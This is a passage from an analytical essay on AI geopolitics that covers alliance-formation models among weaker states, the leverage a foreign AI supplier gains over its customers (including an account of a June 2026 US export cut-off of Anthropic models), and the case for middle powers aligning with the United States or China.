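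The example leaves out anything the leader might offer apart from a share in the contest, such as cheap computing power or military protection. The weakest state gives up 0.04 of the prize by joining the leader instead of the middle state, and the middle state gives up 0.10 by joining the leader instead of the weakest. Either would join the leader for a side benefit worth more than its loss. If the leader's strength doubles to 10 while the others' stays the same, the benefit needed falls to about 0.025 of the prize for the weakest state and 0.06 for the middle one. Increasing returns in building AI can therefore undo the effect of increasing returns in conflict, because they widen the leader's advantage and so reduce the benefit it must offer.

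Binding promises would change the bargaining further. The leader could guarantee the middle state up to 0.44 of the prize, because together they would win 0.94 and the leader expects only 0.50 if the others unite against it. The weakest state could also guarantee up to 0.44, because it and the middle state could win 0.50 together and it would get only 0.06 if the other two united. The middle state's choice would then depend on whose promise it trusted.

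Taken literally, the theorem also predicts that China and the other states will unite against the United States, which has by far the most computing power. Like Waltz's theory, it ranks rivals by strength alone, so it doesn't account for Japan's fear of China. It applies best to states that regard both powers as equally dangerous.

The United States has accounted for 72% of new AI computing power since 2022, China for 10% and everyone else for 18%. If these shares were strengths in the squared contest, China and all the other states together would have a 13% chance of winning. If the contest depended on the fourth power of strength, they would have about a 2% chance. Each would still do better in that alliance than as the leader's partner, but almost any side benefit of joining the leader would outweigh the difference. This is close to Fiammenghi's second threshold, where opposition becomes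 hopeless.

### How much loss can an alliance bear?

The example assumes that partners lose nothing when they combine. Real partners duplicate work, argue over locations and buy incompatible equipment. Pooling efficiency is the share of their combined strength that remains after these losses. At an efficiency of 0.8, states with strengths of 3 and 2 fight with a strength of 4 instead of 5, and their chance of beating the leader drops from 50% to 39%.

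Both weaker states prefer their own alliance to joining the leader only if the alliance's pooling efficiency is at least about 0.78. Between 0.75 and 0.78, the middle state would still rather stay, but the weakest state would do better with the leader. Below about 0.72, the alliance is worse for both of them than standing alone.

These thresholds assume that an alliance with the leader loses no strength. That may be reasonable if joining means buying a finished service from a single supplier. If the leader's alliance loses strength at the same rate as theirs, the weaker states need an efficiency of only about 0.72 to prefer allying with each other.

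The thresholds also depend on how strongly returns increase. In the next table, the strengths stay at 5, 3 and 2, and only the exponent applied to them in the contest changes.

| Power of strength | Efficiency needed to beat standing alone | Efficiency needed for both to prefer it to joining the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (proportional) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

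The more decisive a small edge is, the more waste a counter-alliance can absorb and still be worthwhile. If rewards are merely proportional to strength, any waste makes the alliance not worthwhile. A government should therefore tolerate an inefficient joint programme if it expects AI to settle a war or control of a whole industry, but not if it expects AI to make everyone somewhat richer.

### Partners who might turn on each other

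Skaperdas holds each player's strength fixed, but governments choose how much to spend, and they have reason to spend less when an ally spends more. Bloch reports a three-player model by Esteban and Sákovics in which players choose their effort and extra effort becomes steadily more burdensome. In the model, two-player alliances never form because allies would free-ride on each other's effort and have to share the prize.

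*Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict* (Garfinkel, 2004) uses different assumptions and finds that alliances can be stable without increasing returns if there are enough players. In this model, free-riding helps keep alliances stable because it reduces how much everyone spends on fighting. The "only if" half of Skaperdas's theorem therefore doesn't hold under all assumptions.

Some distrust between allies can help them. *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, by Niou and Zeigler, models three players who divide their resources between production and fighting. A side's chance of winning is proportional to the resources it puts into fighting. Two players can ally, but their alliance may collapse, leaving everyone to fight everyone else. Because of this risk, each ally arms partly against the other, so both free-ride less and the alliance is more likely to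 win. With three equal players, allies do better under any risk of collapse below one half than under no risk.

Niou and Zeigler conclude that it is generally better to "bandwagon with friends but to balance with enemies". In one of their examples, a player with 30% of all resources can ally with an equal or with a stronger player who has 40%. The alliance with the equal has a 50% risk of collapse, compared with 25% for the alliance with the stronger player. The player still prefers its equal, because a stronger ally would be more dangerous if it turned on its partner.

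They also give an example of bandwagoning, in which an alliance with the equal player has a 95% risk of collapse and one with the stronger player has a 5% risk. At those values, however, their payoff formula gives the weak player slightly more for balancing (0.113) than for bandwagoning (0.111). Bandwagoning comes out ahead only if the 5% risk falls below about 2%. Even if neither alliance could collapse, balancing would have the higher payoff, at 0.124 against 0.114, so with these resources the formula favours balancing more strongly than their conclusion suggests.

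For AI, it therefore matters who the alternative partner is. Japan may reasonably think that an AI partnership with China is likely to collapse and that one with the United States is not. But a partnership with South Korea or France would carry a risk of collapse far below 95%, and on this model Japan could tolerate even considerable friction.

A state may also want to be on the winning side, as Turkey did in 1945. Powell's *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition* (2017) models this motive. Two rivals fight until one gives up, and neither knows how long the other can last. A third party cares which of them wins, but it also values having backed the winner, and it may gain or lose from fighting in the meantime. Powell identifies a "boomerang" effect that tends to make the third party's choice hard to predict and coalitions unstable over time. His earlier book, *In the Shadow of Power* (1999), also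 has a chapter on alignment decisions.

An expensive AI race resembles a war of attrition, since each side keeps spending without knowing how long the other can afford to. If the comparison holds, weaker states may change sides more often than the stable alliance in the worked example suggests. Because third parties in the model choose whom to support, the effect of their support on the result is hard to measure. Similarly, if many governments adopt the leading AI system, their adoption may be a result of its lead rather than a cause.

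There is some statistical evidence against the theorem. In a working paper, Ruggiero, a doctoral candidate at Princeton, models how countries decide to join wars that others have started, and the estimates suggest that they bandwagon. Joining a war differs from building AI with a partner, and a country may join a likely winner for a share of the spoils, as Schweller argues. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that weak states normally respond to a strong leader by allying with each other.

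### Can states pool chips, data, talent and money?

Whether an AI alliance can reach an efficiency of 0.78 depends on what its members bring. Konishi and Pan (2021), in *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, model contributions that complement one another, so that a mixture is worth more than the same amount from a single partner. Their formula for joint effort is

*E* = (Σ *e*<sub>i</sub><sup>1−σ</sup>)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>,

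where *e*<sub>i</sub> is each member's effort and σ measures how complementary the efforts are. At σ = 0 the efforts simply add up. At σ = 0.2, contributions of 3 and 2 produce a joint effort of 5.9, which amounts to a pooling efficiency of nearly 1.2.

In this model, competing alliances form only if members' efforts are moderately complementary. If one partner's effort easily replaces another's, members do better by leaving. If efforts are highly complementary, everyone wants to be in the largest alliance, and no rival alliance survives.

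In the chip supply chain, Dutch lithography machines, Japanese materials and South Korean memory are complements, worth more together than apart. Two national data centres full of the same processors are close to perfect substitutes. An alliance whose members each supply a different part of the stack could therefore keep most of their combined strength or even add to it, but it would waste much of that strength if each member built its own model and data centre. Governments tend to prefer building their own because each then has a model and data centre it controls.

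Money is the easiest resource for states to pool but one of the hardest to spend jointly, because each government wants its contribution to create jobs at home. The European Union's plan for up to seven AI gigafactories shows how tempting it is to spread a shared budget over many places. A very large training run needs thousands of processors that constantly exchange results, which works best at a single site. Seven centres can serve many users well, but they are less suited to such a run than one centre seven times the size.

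Data has an advantage over money, because one partner can use it without leaving less for the others. The obstacles to sharing it are mainly legal and commercial. Hospitals may not be free to send patient records abroad, and a carmaker will hesitate to share factory data with a foreign competitor. Partners can avoid some of these obstacles if each trains a shared model on its own records and passes on only the changes to the model. This requires common standards and a good deal of trust.

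Skilled researchers who could join an alliance's joint laboratory could also move to California, so the alliance has to pay them enough to stay. If they leave, the leader benefits from part of what the alliance spent on training them. Free-riding makes this worse, because each member would prefer that another pay for the training.

Losses in these areas can compound. If an alliance loses 6% of its strength to duplicated work, 6% to disputes over location, 6% to incompatible systems and 6% to free-riding, its efficiency is 0.94<sup>4</sup>, or 0.78, which is the threshold in the worked example. Four losses of 10% would lower it to 0.66, and the members would do better alone. An alliance building a full rival to an American frontier developer would probably lose more than 6% in several of these areas, particularly in its first years. A narrower project, such as a shared model for medicine or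 industrial robots, could stay above the threshold more easily because it needs fewer joint decisions.

In all of the models, the weaker players own their strength, and the leader can only compete against it. None of them covers an AI alliance that buys its processors from Nvidia and so gets part of its strength from the country it wants to counterbalance. Washington could weaken such an alliance by refusing export licences, so the alliance's pooling efficiency would depend partly on American policy. America also depends on some potential members for lithography machines and memory, so a coalition that included them could threaten to weaken the United States too.

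## How much power does a foreign AI supplier gain over its customers?

If a country buys its processors, cloud services or AI models abroad, the supplier or the supplier's government can withhold them. How much influence this gives them depends on how much the customer and the supplier would each lose if trade stopped.

### How dependence becomes influence

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert O. Hirschman set out to explain how Germany had used trade to put pressure on its neighbours before the Second World War. He argued that both sides lose if trade stops, but the side that would lose less can demand concessions by threatening to stop it. Suppose the fictional country of Tarvia buys 90% of its AI from American companies and accounts for 0.5% of their sales. A break would disrupt Tarvia's ministries and banks but barely affect the companies.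 Hirschman therefore advised small countries not to do too much of their trade with any single great power.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) argue in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* that a supplier can demand only so much, because a customer will comply only if complying harms it less than losing access would. During the Suez crisis, for example, the United States threatened to withhold support for the pound while speculators were attacking it, and Britain agreed to withdraw its troops from the canal. The two countries were allies, so an alliance does not rule out this kind of pressure. But a threat achieves little if the target can find other trading partners. Western sanctions on Russian oil and gas had less effect because China and India kept buying.

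Hirschman mostly compared pairs of countries. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) study networks in which much of the traffic passes through a few hubs. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) explains that a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access (the "chokepoint effect"). Farrell and Newman call this "weaponized interdependence". The state doesn't have to own the hub. SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks, is a Belgian cooperative, but the US government typically presses it to join American financial sanctions.

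A supplier can use a hosted AI model, which runs on its own computers and answers requests over the internet, in both ways. The American company Anthropic keeps customers' data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to investigate misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It has also promised to share its threat reports with the US government before publishing them. A ministry that sends documents to a hosted model has to trust both the company and the government that regulates it, although this is not evidence that officials read foreign customers' conversations.

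A government can also pressure foreign companies instead of their governments. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, point out that a private firm gives less weight than its government to the wider consequences of giving in. A bank might drop its Chinese software to keep an American AI service, even when its country would be better off if all its banks refused.

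### How fast can a supplier cut a customer off?

A threat to withdraw a product is strongest if the customer would lose access long before it could replace the product. The times in the table are rough estimates for a country that imports most of its AI.

| Layer | How fast access can end | What still works | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | At once for imported electricity, slowly for imported equipment | Domestic power stations and installed equipment | Years for new power stations |
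| Chips | Days for new deliveries | Chips already installed, usually for years | Years for a comparable domestic chip |
| Rented cloud computing | Hours | Only data and software with copies elsewhere | Weeks or months if another provider has room, years to build |
| Hosted models | Hours | Models from other suppliers | Hours for simple tasks, months for closely integrated systems |
| Downloaded models | The supplier cannot withdraw them | The whole model, if the customer has hardware to run it | None needed at first, but the model ages |
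| Applications | Hours if online | Software installed locally, without updates | Weeks to years |

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a user of a hosted model never receives its weights, the trained parameters that make up the whole working model when combined with its design. A customer who has downloaded an open-weight model has both the weights and the design, so the maker can withhold only newer versions. Withholding those matters more the faster models improve.

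A customer that owns its chips is less exposed to its supplier than one that uses a hosted model, because the chips keep working after an export ban, though they are hard to replace when they fail. Owners could become more exposed if chips had to check in with their makers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends location verification to keep scarce chips from reaching unauthorised users. A chip that only reported its location would keep running, but one designed to stop after a failed check would leave its owner almost as exposed as the user of a hosted model.

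A foreign supplier's power also depends on who operates the machines. Data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia still depend on American chips and on the companies that run them, according to ORF Middle East. Washington may be able to stop an American-run data centre abroad by giving orders to its operator.

### The cut-off of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government cut off foreigners' access to two leading AI models within hours. Anthropic had earlier given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to its Mythos Preview model to look for vulnerabilities, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026). On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners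 for cyber defence.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing a licence requirement. The company needed the Commerce Department's permission before giving a foreign national anywhere in the world access to either model, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, although the legal definition of a foreign national exempts lawful residents. Some accounts describe the licence requirement as a ban on foreign access, and others as a worldwide shutdown.

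Americans could legally have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models kept working.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that its own older models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all do the same. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law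 did not require such a review.

The legal basis was new. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau had said that using software remotely, without receiving the technology itself, was not an export. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that one of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in specific countries, such as China and Russia, and that nobody had used these powers to require licences for all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. If its reading of the law stands, the government could require licences for many other AI services that foreigners use over the internet.

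On 26 June Lutnick lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of organisations and their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations, so its foreign partners had to wait longer. Fable remained unavailable.

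OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models the same day but released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. About 20 partners had access, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack. Winter-Levy (2026) writes in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that Washington "barred" OpenAI from releasing the models publicly. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls the limit a short-term step requested by the government and objects to making such a process the default. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so the request would have been hard to refuse.

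Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. S&P Global describes the reversal as partial, but the sentence from the letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) covers both models. A week later, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would launch publicly on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites an unnamed source for the government's approval, and Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* reports that the authorities did not confirm it at the time.

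The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treats the episode as a step towards making cut-offs normal. The privacy association IAPP published a different reading, in which officials used the wrong legal tool for a safety problem and did not intend to cut off Europe. This second reading fits the public record better, since Americans lost access too and Washington is not known to have demanded anything from foreign governments. In Hirschman's terms, the United States showed that it could interrupt the trade but didn't use the interruption to bargain with other states.

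Washington did get Anthropic to promise government evaluators earlier access to important models and a significant amount of computing power for testing and research. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate before a release. Foreign customers therefore depend on negotiations between Washington and American companies, but have no part in them.

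### Pressure without a cut-off

A government can influence buyers without interrupting supply, by deciding who gets a licence and on what terms. In January 2025 the Biden administration published rules that sorted countries into three tiers for access to American AI technology. A Carnegie Endowment analysis, which Clayton and colleagues quote, described the aim as using AI exports "as leverage to extract geopolitical and technological concessions". The Trump administration abandoned those rules in May 2025, but the Commerce Department still sends private letters to individual exporters, which, according to Just Security, it has used fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Because the letters are private, a foreign buyer may not learn of a restriction until an order fails to arrive.

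China's leverage comes mainly from physical goods. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) note in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that China threatens to restrict exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, to expand its influence. Such a restriction works more slowly than switching off a hosted model, because manufacturers can draw on stocks and finished equipment keeps running. Its effects may also last longer, since new mines and refineries take years to build. A ban on exports of Chinese electrical equipment for data centres would also act slowly, delaying new construction before it affected existing services.

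Low prices can make later threats to cut off supply more effective. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), a dominant country may subsidise its exports so that industries abroad stay too small to replace them. Free Chinese AI models can have a similar effect, but they give Beijing less leverage because it cannot take back downloaded copies.

Customers also become dependent on a supplier through ordinary use. Staff learn how one model responds, programmers build other software around it, and a bank may have to repeat its safety checks before switching to another. The customer's records may be stored in a form that only the current supplier's tools can easily use. Large IT contractors can extend this dependence to their own clients. Anthropic has announced that the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services will provide Anthropic's Claude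 models to 50,000 employees in 56 countries and build products on them for banks, hospitals and public bodies. A hospital that buys one of these products may depend on an American model without signing a contract with an American company.

### Does a small rival break the supplier's power?

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* includes a formula for the power of a dominant supplier. If we consider only imported AI and assume that customers divide their spending between domestic and imported AI in fixed proportions, it becomes

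*L* = [β / (1 − β)] × *s* × [1 / (σ − 1)] × ln[1 / (1 − ω)].

*L* measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much profit firms in the customer's country would lose if the supplier cut them off. A firm will reject any demand that would cost it more than being cut off. *s* is the share of firms' input spending that goes to imported AI, and ω is the share of those imports that the supplier controls. A higher σ means that firms can more easily replace one foreign supplier with another. β measures returns to scale, and Clayton and colleagues set it at 0.8.

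The last term makes power rise faster and faster as the supplier approaches complete control. The table applies the formula to Tarvia, whose firms spend 1% of their input budgets on imported AI. It uses the economists' two values of σ, one for financial services, which are hard to replace, and one for other goods and services, which are easier to replace. The economists give no value for AI.

| Share of AI imports the supplier controls | Loss of profit if substitutes are poor (σ = 1.78) | Loss of profit if substitutes are good (σ = 6) |
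|---|---|---|
| 99% | 21.0% | 3.6% |
| 95% | 14.2% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 11.1% | 1.8% |
| 85% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 7.9% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 3.5% | 0.6% |

The first alternative supplier helps customers a great deal, but a company or country with 80% of the market can still make large demands. When a supplier's market share falls from 99% to 90%, its power falls by almost half, but a further fall to 80% reduces that power by less than a third. Even in the fuller formula, with the values Clayton and colleagues use for finance, the second reduction is only about a third. These results support a weaker claim than theirs. They argue that a rival with 10% of the market is enough for a small or medium-sized economy to withstand much of the coercion.

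The quality of the alternatives matters even more than the supplier's market share. With good substitutes, a supplier that controls 99% of the market can threaten a loss of 3.6%, about the same as a supplier with half the market when substitutes are poor. In AI, the leader's power therefore depends heavily on the frontier premium (the gap in usefulness between the best models and cheap alternatives). If a downloaded Chinese model can do nearly everything a ministry needs, Washington gains little from controlling most of the market for hosted models. It gains much more if the ministry needs work that only the best model can do, such as finding obscure security flaws.

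Lock-in lowers the elasticity of substitution between suppliers (σ), because even a good rival product is a poor substitute if switching takes a year. Economies of scale also lower it by keeping competitors small and unattractive. In this way, the increasing returns to adoption that Arthur described can turn into political power.

The formula probably understates the danger of a sudden cut-off. It measures the medium-run loss, after firms have had time to rearrange their purchases, whereas Fable's users lost access on a Friday evening. It also assumes that the customer is too small to affect world prices, which is reasonable if Washington cuts off only Tarvia. But the June order applied to every foreign country at once, and a rival with a tenth of the market could not have taken on all those countries' most demanding work without far more computing power.

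A supplier country's market share also has to include every company its government can command. A ministry that divides its work equally between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI is well protected if one of them fails, but the United States still controls 100% of its supply. Clayton and colleagues make a similar adjustment when they add allies' exports to America's. Together, the United States and its allies often control more than 80% or 90% of a country's imported financial services, which the economists give as a reason why these governments use financial sanctions so often.

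### What does a cut-off cost the supplier?

A supplier that cuts off customers loses revenue immediately, and customers who no longer trust it may move to a rival or pay for their own systems. After the June order, politicians in the United Kingdom, Canada, France and the Netherlands called access to frontier AI "critical infrastructure", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, describes a rush towards nationally controlled AI.

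There is less evidence that customers left. Fortune (2026) reported on 16 June that the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese. But demand there for Chinese models had already overtaken demand for American ones, and the figures covered a week that was mostly over when Lutnick sent the letter. OpenRouter's users can also switch models easily, unlike a bank that has spent months fitting one into its systems.

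Lost revenue restrains a government less than it restrains a company. When officials issued an order that Anthropic opposed, the company bore the commercial cost and they did not. Blocking a chip sale may cost almost nothing, because American AI companies want more processors than they can buy. If Washington blocks a sale to Tarvia, Nvidia can probably sell the same chips at home. This makes a threat to withhold chips more believable while the shortage lasts. If supply caught up with demand, Nvidia would lose the sale, and foreign buyers would have more bargaining power.

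Loss of trust is a stronger argument for restraint because it reduces the government's own future power. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, countries that expect coercion subsidise domestic alternatives and restrict the dominant supplier's products, even though this makes everyone poorer. The dominant country can therefore end up with more power by accepting rules that limit its demands. Lutnick did the opposite by acting through private letters and reserving the right to change their terms. The supplier can also try to stop its customers from diversifying, and *Hosting is not capturing* argues that states that control a hub usually do.

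But a government that carries out one threat makes its next one more credible. The June order probably made another American cut-off more believable and gave customers a reason to prepare for one. They can prepare quickly where a downloaded model is good enough for the job. Preparing for a loss of chips takes years, and Washington would meanwhile keep most of its leverage, even over governments that no longer trusted it.

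## What is the case for joining one of the AI powers?

A country that joins one of the AI powers accepts dependence on it in return for better AI than it could build itself. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) presents aligning with the United States or China as one of four reasonable strategies for middle powers. The other three are specialising in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands does with lithography machines; sharing costs and bargaining jointly with other states, as EU members do; and hedging by combining products from several countries.

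An aligned state commits fully to one power's technology and expects guaranteed access, lower costs and some security in return. Chatham House thinks this can be the most rational choice for states that face acute threats, lack technical capacity or already have close ties with one of the leaders. By aligning, they also avoid having to make rival systems run together, which takes engineers that many governments don't have. The main example is the United Arab Emirates, which has more to offer than most states. It used its capital, energy and location to become the first foreign partner in the American Stargate data-centre project, and got access to advanced models as part of the deal.

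Chatham House also describes alignment as a bet that the chosen power will stay willing and able to supply its partner. It advises "informed dependence", which means putting the terms in writing, keeping enough skilled staff to judge imported systems, and planning a way out.

### Adopting AI instead of racing to build it

*The Race Worth Winning*, by the policy analysts Leicht and Ball (2026), argues that middle powers can still lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. According to the summary published by the Foundation for American Innovation, these countries were never going to win the race to develop frontier AI. But unlike many of the poorest countries, they have working industries and bureaucracies for AI to improve.

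Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that catching up is hard because the most ambitious projects outside the United States and China aim for the computing capacity that America had a year earlier, and America keeps building. National AI companies such as France's Mistral can make things worse if governments expect too much of them. A government that has put a few hundred million into one will be tempted to wait another year for results and meanwhile push its ministries and firms towards an inferior product. Leicht recommends that governments give such companies limited support and import the best models from abroad.

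Leicht argues that small differences in AI capability could matter a lot, so a cheaper model that is a few months behind may not be good enough. Firms with slightly worse AI may lose to foreign competitors, much as slower traders lose in financial markets, and a tax office could be overwhelmed by filings written with better models than its own. The strongest argument is about security. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that attackers will have near-frontier models whatever the US government decides, so a state that loses access to frontier models could have to defend itself against them without the best tools.

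The economic argument is less certain. Leicht told Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview that a lead of a few months may matter little when a new product takes 24 months to manufacture and ship. It would matter more if automation shortened that time, because each improvement would feed into the next sooner. The case for importing frontier AI therefore depends on the frontier premium (the extra value of using the most advanced models), which differs between uses such as cyber defence and furniture design.

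Countries that import AI might also keep most of the gains from it. An essay from the research organisation Forethought notes that AI creates economic value only in combination with factories, skilled workers, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. Foreign customers could become much richer without owning a frontier model if several AI companies compete on price, but they will keep less of the gains if one company or government can set the price.

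### The Forethought plan

The same essay proposes a conditional form of joining for liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It assumes that American companies will probably be the first to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that the United States might then produce as much as 99% of the world's output.

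1. America might lose to China, either in reaching superintelligence or in the industrial boom that follows. It therefore needs its allies' chips, equipment and diplomatic support.
2. The allies provide that support, but demand the same commercial terms that American companies get and comparable access for their armed forces.
3. Meanwhile they build a relationship with China, the only other source of frontier AI.
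4. If Washington refuses them access and Beijing offers it, they sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

Forethought admits that the last step is far outside what governments would consider today.

The first two steps are bandwagoning for profit, as Schweller defines it. The third resembles hedging, because it offsets the first two and creates a fallback. But the plan fails Kuik's first test for hedging, because the allies openly take America's side. It is best described as bandwagoning with a hedge used as a bargaining threat. Unlike an ordinary hedge, a threat works only if Washington knows about it. American officials may therefore trust an ally with less if it advertises that it could leave.

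An ally's threat to side with China is believable only if the ally would be better off with China than with an America that withheld its best AI. The states that could withhold the most from America are mainly those for which changing sides would be most dangerous. It is almost unimaginable that Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory, would be better off with China. Japan and South Korea would be giving up American military protection, and the Netherlands relies on the same protection against Russia. Brazil could turn to China at much less risk, but it makes no chips or lithography machines that Washington would miss.

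American allies could make a smaller threat. The Dutch government could threaten to stop enforcing American restrictions on sales to China, or South Korean companies could threaten to fill American orders for memory chips last. Washington would be more likely to believe these threats because neither country would have to leave its alliance to carry them out, but it would also have less reason to give in.

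### The case for joining China

China competes on price and openness. Before Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, the best model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI cost about $1.71 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), compared with about $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026). DeepSeek's models cost less than 1% as much as comparable American ones. Buyers also give up less quality than they used to. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures put K3 within one generation of the best American models.

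Beijing presents these products as help for countries that the present order has left behind. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping used the launch of WAICO to promise AI as an "international public good" and to warn that unequal access could cause "new historical injustices". Since 2024, the Chinese foreign ministry has also run a programme to share models, expertise and digital infrastructure with developing countries.

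For many users the main attraction is control. Lawrence Nderu, a Kenyan computing researcher, told the state newspaper China Daily (2026) that open-weight models let African teams host systems locally. An article in South Africa's Mail & Guardian praises Chinese models for their accessibility and efficiency. The United States instead offers "full-stack" packages of chips, models, applications and standards, which Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) criticises for making partners dependent. A supporter of the export programme agrees in the Washington Examiner that the choice of vendor is almost impossible to reverse, but counts American legal oversight as an advantage and adds that companies from allied countries can join the export consortia.

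China cannot take back a downloaded model, so countries that have one do not need to trust China to keep providing it. But Leicht asks whether Chinese companies will keep publishing their best models once other countries depend on them.

The popularity of Chinese models is poor evidence of alignment with China. By late 2025 they accounted for more than 45% of downloads among leading open models on the largest hosting site, according to the Atlantic Council. But Chan and O'Brien (2026), in *Cheaper, open and intelligent*, report that American companies such as the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase are also switching to Chinese models to save money. African governments are using both powers without joining either. *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa* finds that their farming projects combine American start-ups and technical innovation with Chinese infrastructure and training.

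A state joins China more fully when it also buys Chinese cloud services, data centres and chips. Sharma expects China to repeat what Huawei did in telecoms by giving away the model weights and making customers dependent on the products sold around them. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, worries most about governments that do nothing until they urgently need AI and then accept Chinese infrastructure on bad terms.

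For now, China has too few chips to equip many partners. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition* that China will make only 1–2% as many AI chips as the United States in 2026. A state that gave up American processors to join China could have excellent free models but too little hardware to run them. The shortage is also why the last step of the Forethought plan would alarm Washington, since China lacks Dutch machines and South Korean memory.

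### Will the leader keep its promises?

Washington has good reasons to want partners now. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) urges Washington to win over treaty allies and undecided countries in the Global South before China can offer a credible alternative. Leicht, who helped write both that paper and the advice to importers, sees the interests of Washington and the importers as largely compatible.

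The United States also needs places to build data centres, because projects at home face slow grid connections and growing local opposition. In a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre over $500 million, or more than 5% of its lifetime value, and would drop the United States from second to fifth among the ten countries they compare. A country that can connect a site quickly therefore has something valuable to offer the United States.

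Both reasons could disappear. If China falls far behind or the United States solves its electricity problem, partners will be worth less. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) shows how a growing lead affects bargaining. In its example, two powers compete for 10,000 units of resources, and the loser is left with 1. Both are cautious, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. At even odds, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of competing, so 5,000 each would be a huge improvement for both. The table extends the calculation to other odds.

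| Leader's chance of winning everything | Least the leader would accept | Most the rival could get in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,900 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| 95% | 6,300 | 3,700 |
| 99% | 9,100 | 900 |

The leader accepts an equal split until its chance of winning reaches about 92%. After that, the rival's best possible deal gets worse quickly.

The essay is about the United States and China, but a similar logic applies to a follower that could never win by itself. If victory is worth 100 to the United States and Japan's help raises the US chance of winning from 50% to 60%, that help is worth up to 10. If the United States later has a 98% chance alone and 99% with Japan, the help is worth at most 1, so Japan should bargain early.

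Bargaining early leads to a second difficulty. If Washington promises Japan a reward of 8 after victory, both gain from the agreement when they sign it. But once America has won, it no longer needs Japan and can keep the 8 by breaking its word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A generous promise doesn't solve it, because a larger reward gives Washington more to gain from breaking its word.

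In 1943 Britain and the United States secretly agreed to pool their nuclear weapons work, and British scientists made important contributions to the American project. After the war the United States shut its partners, Britain and Canada, out of decisions and denied them the bomb. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites this precedent in discussing joint AI projects. Britain regained full cooperation in 1958, partly because it had tested thermonuclear weapons of its own and partly because the Soviet launch of Sputnik had made the United States more interested in allied science.

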